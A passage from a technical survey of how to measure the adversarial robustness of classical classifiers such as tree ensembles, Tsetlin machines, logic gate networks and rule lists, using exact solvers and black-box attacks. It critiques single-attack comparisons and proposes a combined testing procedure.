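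Other norms use a different objective. For L0, the program minimises a + b, because raising x₁ further does not increase the L0 distance once x₁ has changed. For L2, it minimises the squared distance, 0.0025a + 0.04b + 0.06c. For L∞, it minimises an extra variable t that must be at least as large as the change to each feature, so 0.05a + 0.20c ≤ t and 0.20b ≤ t.

Deeper trees need the leaf variables. For example, a tree that applies test a first, and test b only if a is true, has leaves u (both true), v (a true, b false) and w (a false). The constraints are u + v + w = 1, u + v = a, and u ≤ b ≤ 1 − v. If a and b are both 1, w and v must be 0, so u = 1. If a is 0, w must be 1 and b can take either value.

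The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement. In the L1 example, the smallest change is then 0.13, with a = 1, b = 0.4 and c = 0. No real change can be smaller, so r\* is at least 0.13. The solver then tries b = 0 and b = 1 separately, and keeps splitting until it has solved each case or shown that the case cannot improve on the best solution so far. In this example, it finds that r\* is 0.25.

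The program can include rules about which inputs are valid, for example that exactly one of several yes/no features equals 1. It can also weight changes by how much they cost the attacker. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* notes that a new domain name costs a spammer less than renting a new server. The paper's best Twitter spam detector trained with such costs in mind made evasion 10.6 times as expensive for an exact attacker.

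### What each result proves

| Result | What it proves |
|---|---|
| An attack finds an error at distance D | r\* is at most D |
| An attack finds no error within ε | Nothing |
| A solver finishes with a minimum of D | r\* is D |
| A solver proves that no error exists within ε | r\* is greater than ε |
| A solver stops early | r\* lies between its lower bound and the best error it found |

Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven classifiers to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and measured, under four norms, how much 100 images had to change to fool each one. The boosted trees and the random forest had test errors of only 0.25% and 0.20%, but they were the least robust of the seven under every norm.

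The solver gave exact figures for the trees, two linear classifiers and a model built from maxima of linear functions, and the trees were the least robust of these. The figures for the neural network and the support vector machine come from heuristic attacks such as PGD, so these two models may be less robust than they look. The trees' ranking below the neural network is therefore less certain than their ranking below the other three models with exact figures.

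Kantchelian and colleagues also trained a hardened boosted model on more than 11 million altered images, each with up to 28 changed pixels. They made the images with a faster white-box method that finds which single-feature changes would send the input down each branch of a tree. The solver could not finish any exact search on the hardened model within a day, so they limited each search to an hour and reported the best error found.

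The hardened model's figure rose under L0. This suggests greater robustness but does not prove it, because a longer search might have found a smaller change. Under L1, L2 and L∞, its figures were lower than the original model's exact minima. Since the hardened model's true minima can be no higher than these figures, the hardening made the model less robust under those three norms.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, ran the same program on forests of 5 to 125 trees, each 3 to 9 levels deep. Solving time rose exponentially, or as a high power, with both the depth and the number of trees. They note that measuring robust accuracy only requires checking whether any change within a fixed limit causes an error, which can be much easier than finding the smallest change that does.

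### Logic solvers for Tsetlin machines and logic gate networks

For models with yes/no inputs, the natural tool is a SAT solver, which finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that there are none. *Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines* expresses a robustness check as such a formula:

1. Create a variable for each input that is true if the attacker flips that input.
2. Require that at most k of these variables are true.
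3. Work out which clauses vote, given the flipped inputs.
4. Count the votes on each side and require the answer to differ from the original one.

A solution to the formula is an adversarial example. If the solver proves that no solution exists, no set of up to k flips can change the answer. For the four-clause machine from earlier, at (1, 0, 1) with k = 1, the only solution is to flip x₂.

Steps 2 and 4 involve counting, which a logical formula cannot do directly. The encoding therefore keeps a running count, where r(i, j) is true if at least j of the first i items are true:

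r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) OR (item i AND r(i − 1, j − 1))

For votes of 1, 0 and 1, r(3, 2) is true because the third vote is 1 and at least one of the first two is also 1.

The paper tested three Tsetlin models on 200 MNIST images and gave the solver 300 seconds for each check:

| Clauses | Flips allowed | Robust | Not robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 171 | 29 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 184 | 16 | 0 |
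| 2,000 | 1 | 184 | 16 | 0 |
| 500 | 3 | 45 | 117 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 29 | 28 | 143 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 193 |

With three flips allowed, the largest model's robust share could be anywhere from 2.5% to 92%. The upper bound is 92% because one flip was already enough for an attack to succeed on 16 images. With five flips, the solver did not finish any checks on that model.

Even the completed checks do not give r\* for the whole digit classifier. The classifier has a separate machine for each digit and chooses the digit with the highest vote total, but the paper checked only whether a single machine's yes/no answer could change. Such a change does not always affect which digit wins, and a different digit can win even if every machine's answer stays the same.

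Film reviews have only two classes, so the check does apply to the whole classifier in that case. For the more accurate of the two models tested, adding or removing one word could change the predicted class of 44 of 100 reviews.

Logic gate networks are made of logical operations, so each gate translates directly into a formula. Kresse and colleagues put two copies of the network into one formula, with a different input for each. The formula sorts the output bits of each class so that the solver can compare how many are ones. It also requires both inputs to be valid, which excludes thermometer codes such as 1011 that no real value produces.

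Their check covers all possible inputs. It determines whether any two similar inputs get different labels when the network's confidence on the first is above a threshold. Confidence is the winning class's share of all outputs equal to 1. If no such pair exists for a threshold of 0.8, then no input with confidence above 0.8 has an adversarial example within the limit. The check gives no such guarantee for inputs with lower confidence. Fixing the first input and dropping the threshold would turn it into an ordinary robustness check for that input.

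The networks were small, with three layers of 50 to 300 gates and 7 to 16 features before encoding. When Kresse and colleagues used the method to test fairness, the solver finished within eight hours on every dataset except one of German loan applicants, where it failed on most networks with more than 100 gates per layer.

### The leaf-tuple attack

Zhang and colleagues give up the guarantee of an exact answer in return for speed. Their leaf-tuple attack describes an input by the leaves it reaches, one in each tree, and changes one leaf at a time:

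1. Start from a random input that the model gets wrong, and use binary search to bring it closer to the original.
2. List the leaves it reaches. Together they define a box. Move to the point of the box closest to the original.
3. Find the trees whose thresholds prevent the point from moving any closer.
4. In each of these trees, consider every other leaf that is compatible with the leaves reached in the remaining trees.
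5. Of the resulting boxes that still cause an error, move to the one closest to the original. Repeat from step 3 until none is closer than the current box.

For the same input (0.45, 0.10), suppose the attack starts from (0.90, 0.50), where all three tests are true. In the box where these tests hold, the closest point to the input is the corner (0.70, 0.30), at an L2 distance of 0.32. Changing the leaf in the third tree lets x₁ drop below 0.70, and the score stays positive. The closest point is then (0.50, 0.30), at a distance of 0.206, which is the exact minimum.

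But if the attack starts from (0.90, 0.10), step 2 takes it to (0.70, 0.10), at a distance of 0.25. From there, changing the second tree's leaf gives a misclassified input that is further away, changing the third tree's leaf gives a correctly classified one, and no input changes the first tree's leaf alone. The search stops there, just as HopSkipJump did. Zhang and colleagues therefore use 20 random starts and add random changes so that the search can move on from such points.

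In deeper trees, changing one leaf can change several features at once, which helps the attack get past points where changing any single feature would not improve the result. On boosted trees for MNIST, the average L2 change was 0.229 for a search that changed one feature at a time and 0.108 for the leaf-tuple attack, which changes one leaf at a time. Searching every leaf of every tree reduced the average to 0.081 but took about 23 times as long as the leaf-tuple attack.

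### How far black-box attacks fall short of the exact answer

Exact answers make it possible to measure how good a black-box attack is. Zhang and colleagues compared three black-box attacks and their own with the mixed-integer program on ordinary boosted trees. The third black-box attack, Cube, comes from Andriushchenko and Hein. It moves a few random features at a time to the edge of the L∞ limit and keeps the change if it weakens the correct class. The table shows the average L∞ change that each method found, with all features scaled from 0 to 1:

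| Dataset | Exact minimum | Leaf-tuple | Cube | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT | Time per exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.530 | 0.256 | 0.258 | 0.013 seconds |
| MNIST | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.117 | 0.195 | 375 seconds |
| Web spam | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 27.5 seconds |
| Forest cover | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.047 | 10 minutes |
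| HIGGS | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 52 minutes |

On MNIST, the average change was 13.93 times the exact minimum for Sign-OPT, 8.36 times for HopSkipJump, 4 times for Cube and 2.07 times for the leaf-tuple attack, which took 0.24 seconds per image. These ratios are approximate because the exact average for MNIST covers only 50 images, while the other averages cover 500. The choice of norm does not explain the gap, since under L2 the average change on MNIST was about 28 times the exact minimum for Sign-OPT and about 34 times for HopSkipJump.

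A gap this large can make a robustness estimate meaningless. Suppose the exact minimum were 0.014 for every image and HopSkipJump always returned 0.117. With a limit of 0.05, robust accuracy would be 0%, but HopSkipJump would find no adversarial examples within the limit, so the evaluator would report the model's full clean accuracy.

Comparisons between models are also less reliable, because the gap varies so much. HopSkipJump overestimated the distance by 15% on the breast cancer model and by a factor of nearly 30 on the web spam model. It also found a larger distance for the MNIST model (0.117) than for the forest cover model (0.074), although the exact minimum is larger for the forest cover model.

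HopSkipJump would also give a misleading measure of how well a defence works. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on boosted trees trained to resist attacks. On MNIST, the exact minimum was 0.270, about 19 times that of the ordinary model. HopSkipJump's average rose only from 0.117 to 0.389, which would suggest that the training made the model about three times as robust. The attacks came much closer to the exact minimum on the hardened model, with HopSkipJump at 1.4 times the minimum and Cube at 1.1 times.

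### Intrusion detectors where the searches agreed

Black-box results can also be nearly right. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained a random forest and an XGBoost model to detect attacks in network traffic records. The alarm threshold allowed false alarms on about 1% of normal traffic. Zaro then altered the records of known attacks and measured how many the models still detected.

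The attacker could change only 42 of the 82 features, such as those describing the size and timing of the packets the attacker sends. It could not change features describing replies from the victim's computer or various protocol settings. The L∞ limits applied to the logarithms of the features, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. A limit of 0.2 let the typical feature roughly double, and 0.5 let it grow fivefold.

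Zaro used three kinds of search on the trees. SimBA tried only the two ends of each feature's permitted range, so it could miss an error in between. A tree-aware search read the thresholds from the model and tried values on either side of up to 24 of them per feature. The third was Kantchelian and colleagues' exact program, with the same limits and the same 42 features. The figures are the share of altered attacks that the model still detected:

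| Model | Limit | SimBA | Tree-aware search | Exact program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8–99.9% |
| XGBoost | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Random forest | 0.5 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 98.8–99.3% |
| XGBoost | 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.3–99.7% |

The exact program found 55 confirmed evasions. It gives ranges because 49 cases remained undecided across all runs. In these, the solver either ran out of time or returned a solution that did not fool the real model.

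The reported number of attacks that XGBoost missed was slightly higher with the tree-aware search than with the exact program, even though an exact search cannot miss an error that another search finds within the same limits. The tests must have differed a little in the records they used, the limits they enforced or the way they counted. The discrepancy is at most 0.3 percentage points, so it hardly affects the conclusion that the trees were robust.

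With a limit of 0.5, SimBA cut a convolutional network's detection rate on the same kind of data to 18.7%, so a weak attack alone does not explain the trees' resistance. Zaro suggests that the trees may rely heavily on features the attacker could not change, but did not test this explanation.

The exact results apply only to small changes to known attacks. When Zaro left a whole family of attacks out of the training data, the forest detected 76.2% of that family on average and XGBoost only 40.2%.

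The July 2026 study by Rajhans and Khawarev found much more fragile trees. On the UNSW-NB15 traffic data, their random forest's accuracy fell almost to zero under Square Attack once the perturbation limit exceeded 0.167. Both studies' findings can be true, because a successful attack and a completed exact search are proofs about different models under different rules.

The restriction to 42 features is one important difference, because Rajhans and Khawarev let their attacks alter features regardless of whether a real attacker could control them. They also counted errors on normal traffic, whereas Zaro counted only attacks that escaped detection. Zaro also set a threshold that made escape difficult.

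The scale of the features may matter as much. Suppose most connections have about 10 packets, but a few very large ones raise the standard deviation to 1,000. A limit of 0.3 standard deviations then allows an attack to add 300 packets to an ordinary connection. On Zaro's logarithmic scale, a limit that lets a feature double would allow the attack to add only about 10. Nobody has run the exact program on the July models with Zaro's restrictions, so we don't know how much each difference contributes.

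## Whether one black-box test can compare every kind of classifier

Zaro's forest and the much more fragile one of Rajhans and Khawarev are hard to compare because the two studies used different attacks under different rules. The obvious remedy is to put every classifier through the same test, and the case for doing so has three premises:

1. Comparing different kinds of classifier requires a test that all of them can take.
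2. An attack that only queries the classifier can run on all of them.
3. If every classifier faces the same attack, with the same perturbation limit and query budget, the scores are comparable.

If all three premises are true, one black-box test could rank a neural network, a forest and a set of rules. Kotyan and Vargas argue for the first two and assume the third.

### Kotyan and Vargas's test

Kotyan and Vargas start from four problems with existing evaluations. Many attacks depend on particular features of a model, such as its gradient. Evaluators often run too few kinds of attack. Some supposed adversarial images have changed so much that people can't recognise them either. Results also depend on the size of the perturbation, so studies that set different limits on it can't be compared.

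They answer the first problem with black-box attacks and the next two with the L0 and L∞ norms. They leave out L1 and L2 because these norms don't control how a change is spread over the image. As an example, they show an unrecognisable image whose L2 change is 356 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is less than altering a single colour pixel can produce.

Their L0 attack changes a fixed number of pixels by any amount, so it searches over five numbers for each changed pixel, two for position and three for colour. Their L∞ attack can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each by up to a fixed number of steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Both attacks search for changes that lower the probability of the correct class.

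To address the fourth problem, they fix four robustness levels (1, 3, 5 and 10), measured in pixels for L0 and in steps for L∞. A model that no attack breaks at level 1 is called "1-pixel-safe" under L0 or "1-threshold-safe" under L∞. With CMA-ES as the search method, the eight attacks (four levels for each norm) can take about 317,000 queries per image.

They tested seven neural networks and three defences on 100 random CIFAR-10 images. The table gives some of the results as attack success rates, which they call "adversarial accuracy":

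| Model | Clean accuracy | L0: 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | L∞: 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 95.1% | 11% | 55% | 75% | 94% | 15% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet | 92.7% | 12% | 52% | 73% | 85% | 33% | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| CapsNet | 79.0% | 21% | 37% | 49% | 57% | 13% | 34% | 72% | 97% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 87.1% | 22% | 52% | 66% | 86% | 3% | 12% | 25% | 57% |
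| ResNet, total variance minimization | 47.6% | 16% | 12% | 20% | 24% | 4% | 4% | 6% | 14% |

Every model was vulnerable even at the lowest attack level, but the results depended heavily on the choice of norm. CapsNet, which has an unusual architecture, was the hardest of the seven networks to fool by changing ten pixels, but the L∞ attack at level 10 fooled it on 97% of images. On ResNet, the two attacks had almost the same success rate at level 10, yet about 17% of the images were vulnerable to only one of them.

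Comparing classifiers by attack success rate alone can be badly misleading, because different kinds of classifier often differ in clean accuracy. Total variance minimization, which smooths an image before it reaches the network, has by far the lowest attack success rate in the last column, at 14% compared with 57% for adversarial training. But the network with smoothing classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of images that survive the attack gives nearly equal robust accuracies, about 41% for smoothing and 37% for adversarial training.

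Against the same defence, the attack succeeds 16% of the time with one pixel and 12% with three. An attacker who may change three pixels can do everything that an attacker with one pixel can, so the true rate can't fall. If the images were the same, the three-pixel search missed some errors. Kotyan and Vargas treat results within five points as equal, but with only 100 images, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

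### A common measure or a common attack

The first premise is partly right. A comparison needs a common measure, but robust accuracy and r\* already provide one. An evaluator can use a solver on a forest and PGD on a network and still estimate the same quantity.

The two tools make different errors, which a supporter of the common test could give as a reason to use only one. But switching to a single tool helps only if its error is about the same on both models, which the third premise assumes.

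Comparisons are easier when both kinds of model have a gradient. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ask whether some families of classifier are inherently harder to attack than others. A kernel machine scores an input by summing its weighted similarities to the training examples, and the usual similarity functions are smooth enough for a gradient attack. They attacked both kernel machines and neural networks with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The kernel machines were more robust than ordinarily trained networks, by up to 40 percentage points on tasks with several classes.

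They also compared the models image by image, using 388 pictures of clothing that every model classified correctly. For each model and picture, they repeatedly halved the range of possible limits to find the smallest one at which AutoAttack succeeded. This avoids the problem of unequal clean accuracy, but it leaves out images that any of the models misclassified.

Yadav and colleagues suggest that kernel machines may owe their advantage to a flatter loss, which is harder for an attacker to increase. The result is still in some doubt, because a flat loss can also be a case of gradient masking. To check for this, they ran SPSA, a black-box attack that changes all the features at random and estimates a gradient from the resulting scores. SPSA can also perform poorly on a flat loss, so Square Attack or HopSkipJump would be a more independent check.

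### What a query attack needs from a classifier

Nearly every classifier returns a label, so a label-only attack can run on nearly all of them. Kotyan and Vargas's attacks also need the probability of the correct class, which they use to rank candidates. A rule list that outputs only "approve" or "refuse" doesn't provide that probability.

Software can hide this problem. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a wrapper that presents any Python function to the library's attacks as a classifier. An evaluator could use it to turn "approve" into the scores (1, 0) and "refuse" into (0, 1). A score-based attack would then run without an error, but every candidate would get the same score until one happened to succeed. The evaluator could avoid this by supplying an internal score instead.

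The inputs also have to suit the attack. None of the L∞ levels is large enough to flip a yes/no feature, but the pixel attack is easy to adapt by counting flipped features instead of changed pixels.

Tables that mix numbers and categories are harder to handle. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a toolkit that can repair an attack's output. It rounds values that should be whole numbers. For a category coded as several 0/1 columns, it sets the column with the highest value to 1 and the others to 0.

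Suppose a customer's occupation is encoded as one of three options, starting at (1, 0, 0). If the attack changes it to (0.7, 0.4, 0), the repair restores (1, 0, 0) and undoes the attack. If the attack produces (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the repair gives (0, 1, 0), which is a different occupation and a larger change than the attack made. In both cases the repaired record differs from the one the attack tested, so the evaluator has to query the classifier again. A search that moves only between valid records doesn't need this repair.

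These problems are smaller when the models perform the same task. An evaluator can permit the same input changes for a forest and a network that assess the same loan applications. If a Tsetlin machine needs yes/no features, the conversion counts as part of the classifier, and the attacker still changes the original age or income. So the second premise is mostly true for models that share a task, as long as the evaluator picks an attack that suits the data and the outputs.

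### Why the same attack can be an unequal test

The third premise is where the argument fails, and Kotyan and Vargas's own preliminary experiment shows why. They ran the L∞ attack with two search methods, differential evolution and CMA-ES. At level 10, the success rates were:

| Model | Differential evolution | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82% | 83% |
| CapsNet | 23% | 97% |

CapsNet looks much more robust than ResNet when attacked with differential evolution but less robust when attacked with CMA-ES, even though both searches are black-box and had the same perturbation limit. A shortage of queries doesn't explain why differential evolution failed against CapsNet, since it had about 307,000 per image and CMA-ES had 39,200. Kotyan and Vargas think that some of differential evolution's variables settled too early.

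CMA-ES was a sensible choice for the main tests. But the CapsNet figures for L0 in the main results are identical to those from differential evolution in the preliminary experiment, so those results may mix the two methods. An optimiser chosen on two neural networks also may not suit a forest or an evolved program. On trees, ZOO and Square Attack give conflicting results about which model is more robust, and HopSkipJump comes much closer to the exact minimum perturbation on some models than on others.

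An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so comparing the bounds for two classifiers can't establish which is more robust. If an attack leaves a forest at 60% accuracy and a network at 45%, a better attack might later bring the forest down to 30%.

For image networks, it is reasonable to assume that strong attacks bring the bounds close to the true values, so that the ranking is likely to be right. Researchers have tried many attacks on these networks and know roughly what to expect. The assumption is much less reasonable for rule lists and evolved programs, which hardly anyone has attacked. Carlini and colleagues stress that no attack is strongest on every model, since each relies on assumptions about its target.

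An equal query budget doesn't solve the problem either. It is the right choice for comparing how well two online services would withstand 1,000 queries from an outsider, because a flat score that wastes the attacker's queries is a real obstacle there. But the result is weak evidence of how close the nearest errors are, and it can change if the attacker gets more queries.

Query budgets in the literature vary widely. For a robust MNIST network, *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) cites a Square Attack evaluation with 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, or a million in total. Rajhans and Khawarev gave Square Attack 150 queries. A budget that is sufficient for one model may be far too small for another.

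Published success rates are even harder to compare. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, point out that "success" can involve up to three conditions: a wrong label, a perturbation limit and a query budget. In their example, Square Attack had a reported success rate of 92.2% on the Inception-v3 image network and ZO-ADMM had one of 100%, but only Square Attack had to keep its changes within a limit. Of the 20 attacks they surveyed, only two had reported results under all three conditions.

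A test can also be too easy to separate the models. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports a label-only attack on several kinds of classifier that decide credit card applications. Its success rate was 95.7% on a decision tree, 95.9% on a random forest, 95.8% on XGBoost, 97.4% on logistic regression and 96.8% on TabPFN, a neural network for tables. All five are vulnerable under that test's rules, but the success rates give almost no evidence of which is the most robust. Finding that out would require a test with stricter limits.

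Giving every attack only the predicted label would equalise the information available. But it would discard useful scores from models that provide them, and the attack could still get stuck more often on one model's boundary than on another's.

Classifiers whose answers vary randomly can seem more or less robust than they are. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues named them as the most common kind of model on which gradient-free attacks failed. But randomness can also create false successes. If a classifier gets an unaltered input wrong 1% of the time, an attack that makes 1,000 queries would almost certainly see at least one wrong answer even if it never changed the input. The evaluator should therefore query each supposed adversarial example many times and count it only if the error rate passes a threshold fixed in advance.

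### Whether a network should face PGD when a forest faces only queries

Rajhans and Khawarev attacked their small neural network with FGSM and PGD, and their trees with the three query attacks. They reasoned that using a query attack on a network whose gradient is available would artificially restrict the threat. This is a good reason to use PGD on the network, but not to leave out the query attacks. As a result, no attack was used on both kinds of model.

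On the UNSW-NB15 traffic data, the network's lowest robustness index in the main results was 0.692, under FGSM. The forest's was 0.184, under Square Attack. The network looks much more robust, although its clean accuracy was only 0.774 and the forest's was 0.964. The gap in robustness could come from the models or from the different attacks used on them. Running Square Attack on the network with the same inputs, limits and budget would have helped to tell which, and would have taken at most about 405,000 calls to a very small model.

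The network's figures depended on PGD's step size, as they also did in the phishing tests. In a separate test on the traffic data, its index fell from 0.776 with steps of 0.005 to 0.674 with steps of 0.10.

Kotyan and Vargas's results for PGD also look doubtful. PGD with a limit of 8 fooled ResNet on 55% of images, but their black-box attack with a limit of 5 fooled it on 77%. The black-box attack did better on six of the seven networks despite its smaller limit. They take this as a sign of their attack's strength, but a problem with the PGD runs is more likely, because 20 steps of PGD at about the same limit left Valentim and colleagues' undefended network with almost no correct answers.

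Not using PGD on the network, to make the comparison fair, would be worse. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks and found that even the most advanced ones struggled against networks with simple adversarial training. An evaluator who relied on such attacks could easily miss errors that a gradient attack would find.

The evaluator should attack the network with PGD and the forest with a comparable method that uses its structure, such as the leaf-tuple attack or an exact solver. The evaluator should also run the same query attacks on both. The comparison is fair if the evaluator has searched equally hard for each model's errors, which may require different tools.

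### A testing procedure

No single attack can do this job, but a combination can go a long way:

1. **Fix the rules.** Decide which features an attacker can change, which values are valid, how to measure the change and what counts as an error. Use the same rules for every model.
2. **Choose the inputs.** Run every model on the same inputs and report clean accuracy. For distances, use the inputs that all the models classify correctly.
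3. **Try an exact method.** Even if a solver is too slow for the whole test set, it can show on a sample how far the attacks fall short.
4. **Run attacks of different kinds on every model.** A reasonable minimum is random sampling, a direct search that uses scores, a label-only attack with several starting points and a transfer attack. BIM and PGD are nearly the same attack, so running both adds little.
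5. **Add the strongest attack that each model's structure allows.** Tune it for that model instead of accepting the default settings.
6. **Raise the query budget.** Double it until few new errors appear, separately for each model. Try each attack on a deliberately fragile model too, to make sure that it can find errors where they are known to exist.
7. **Keep the worst result for each input.** Check every adversarial example on the real classifier and discard any that break the rules.

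The third and fifth steps depend on the kind of classifier:

| Classifier | Attack that uses its structure | Exact check |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | PGD with several restarts | Possible for small networks |
| Tree ensemble | Leaf-tuple attack | Mixed-integer program; quick for one-test trees under L∞ |
| Rule list | Search for the nearest input that triggers another rule | Often possible by checking every rule |
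| Tsetlin machine or logic gate network | Flips chosen from a product formula | SAT solver |
| Evolved formula or program | PGD if smooth; otherwise direct search on internal values | Needs an encoding for the operators used |
| Network with trees or rules on top | PGD on the features, or BPDA | Rarely practical for the whole model |

Carlini and colleagues warn against comparisons in which one model does better under one attack and a second model does better under another. Keeping the worst result for each input across all attacks avoids this. An extra attack can then lower a model's robust accuracy but never raise it.

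An exact method can sometimes prove which of two classifiers is more robust. Suppose a forest and a network both classify the same 200 inputs correctly. A solver proves that the forest is robust on 100 of them, finds adversarial examples for 60 and runs out of time on 40. Attacks then break 10 of those 40, so the forest's robust accuracy on these inputs is between 50% and 65%. If attacks break the network on 110 inputs, its robust accuracy is at most 45%, so the forest is more robust on this sample, even though neither exact figure is known. If the attacks had broken only 80, the network's robust accuracy could be as high as 60%, and the ranking would be unknown.

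Such a comparison can therefore show that a classifier no exact method can handle, such as a complicated evolved program, is less robust than another model, but not that it is more robust. Attacks can bring the upper bound on its robustness below the other model's proven robustness, but nobody has a lower bound for it above zero.

A full report would give robust accuracy at several perturbation limits, with separate lower and upper bounds where a solver has run. It would also list the attacks and their settings, the number of queries, the undecided cases and the number of inputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend raising the limits until the attacks succeed on every input. They also ask researchers to release their code and trained models so that others can try attacks the original team missed.

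### Current toolkits and benchmarks

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library, implements most of the attacks in this procedure. It includes Square Attack, HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT, ZOO and PGD, as well as an attack specific to decision trees and both kinds of attack that Kotyan and Vargas used. It accepts models from scikit-learn and XGBoost as well as neural networks. Its latest release, version 1.20.1, came out in July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*.

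Nicolae and colleagues built the distinction between access and gradients into the library. The basic type of classifier only has to return predictions, which is enough for a black-box attack. The library has additional types for models with gradients and for decision trees, and it includes a method for verifying the robustness of tree ensembles. But the evaluator still has to choose the attacks, set the budgets and combine the results.

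Silva and colleagues criticise existing toolkits for leaving so much to the user. AURORA, from November 2026, runs five attacks on a model for tabular data and combines the results into a single robustness score. Four of the attacks use only queries. Each of the five has a version that respects the data's rules and one that doesn't, and comparing the two versions shows how much of a model's apparent weakness comes from impossible inputs.

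AURORA's single score is less helpful. Its standard scenario combines the results of all the attacks, so adding a weak attack can make the same model look more robust. Its worst-case scenario uses only the most effective attack for each goal. This is better, but it still misses inputs that only the other attacks can break.

AURORA also gives less weight to large changes. An adversarial example at twice AURORA's plausibility limit for distance counts as a tenth of a success. As Silva and colleagues describe the rule, the extra penalty for invalid values applies only when a change exceeds that limit, so an impossible record close to the original can still count in full. Excluding invalid records would be simpler and easier to interpret.

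Other current tools concentrate on neural networks. SecML-Torch evaluates deep learning models. The 2025 version of *BlackboxBench* includes 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks and reports 14,950 evaluations, but only on image networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its best score-based and label-only attacks use information from a substitute network. Such a network may approximate another image network well but a forest or rule list badly, so the attacks may rank differently on those classifiers.

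*BlackboxBench* reports query counts alongside success rates, which makes its comparisons of attacks more informative. A comparable benchmark for forests, rule lists and evolved programs would also need valid discrete changes and exact answers for at least some inputs. None of these toolkits and benchmarks seems to have all of these features yet.
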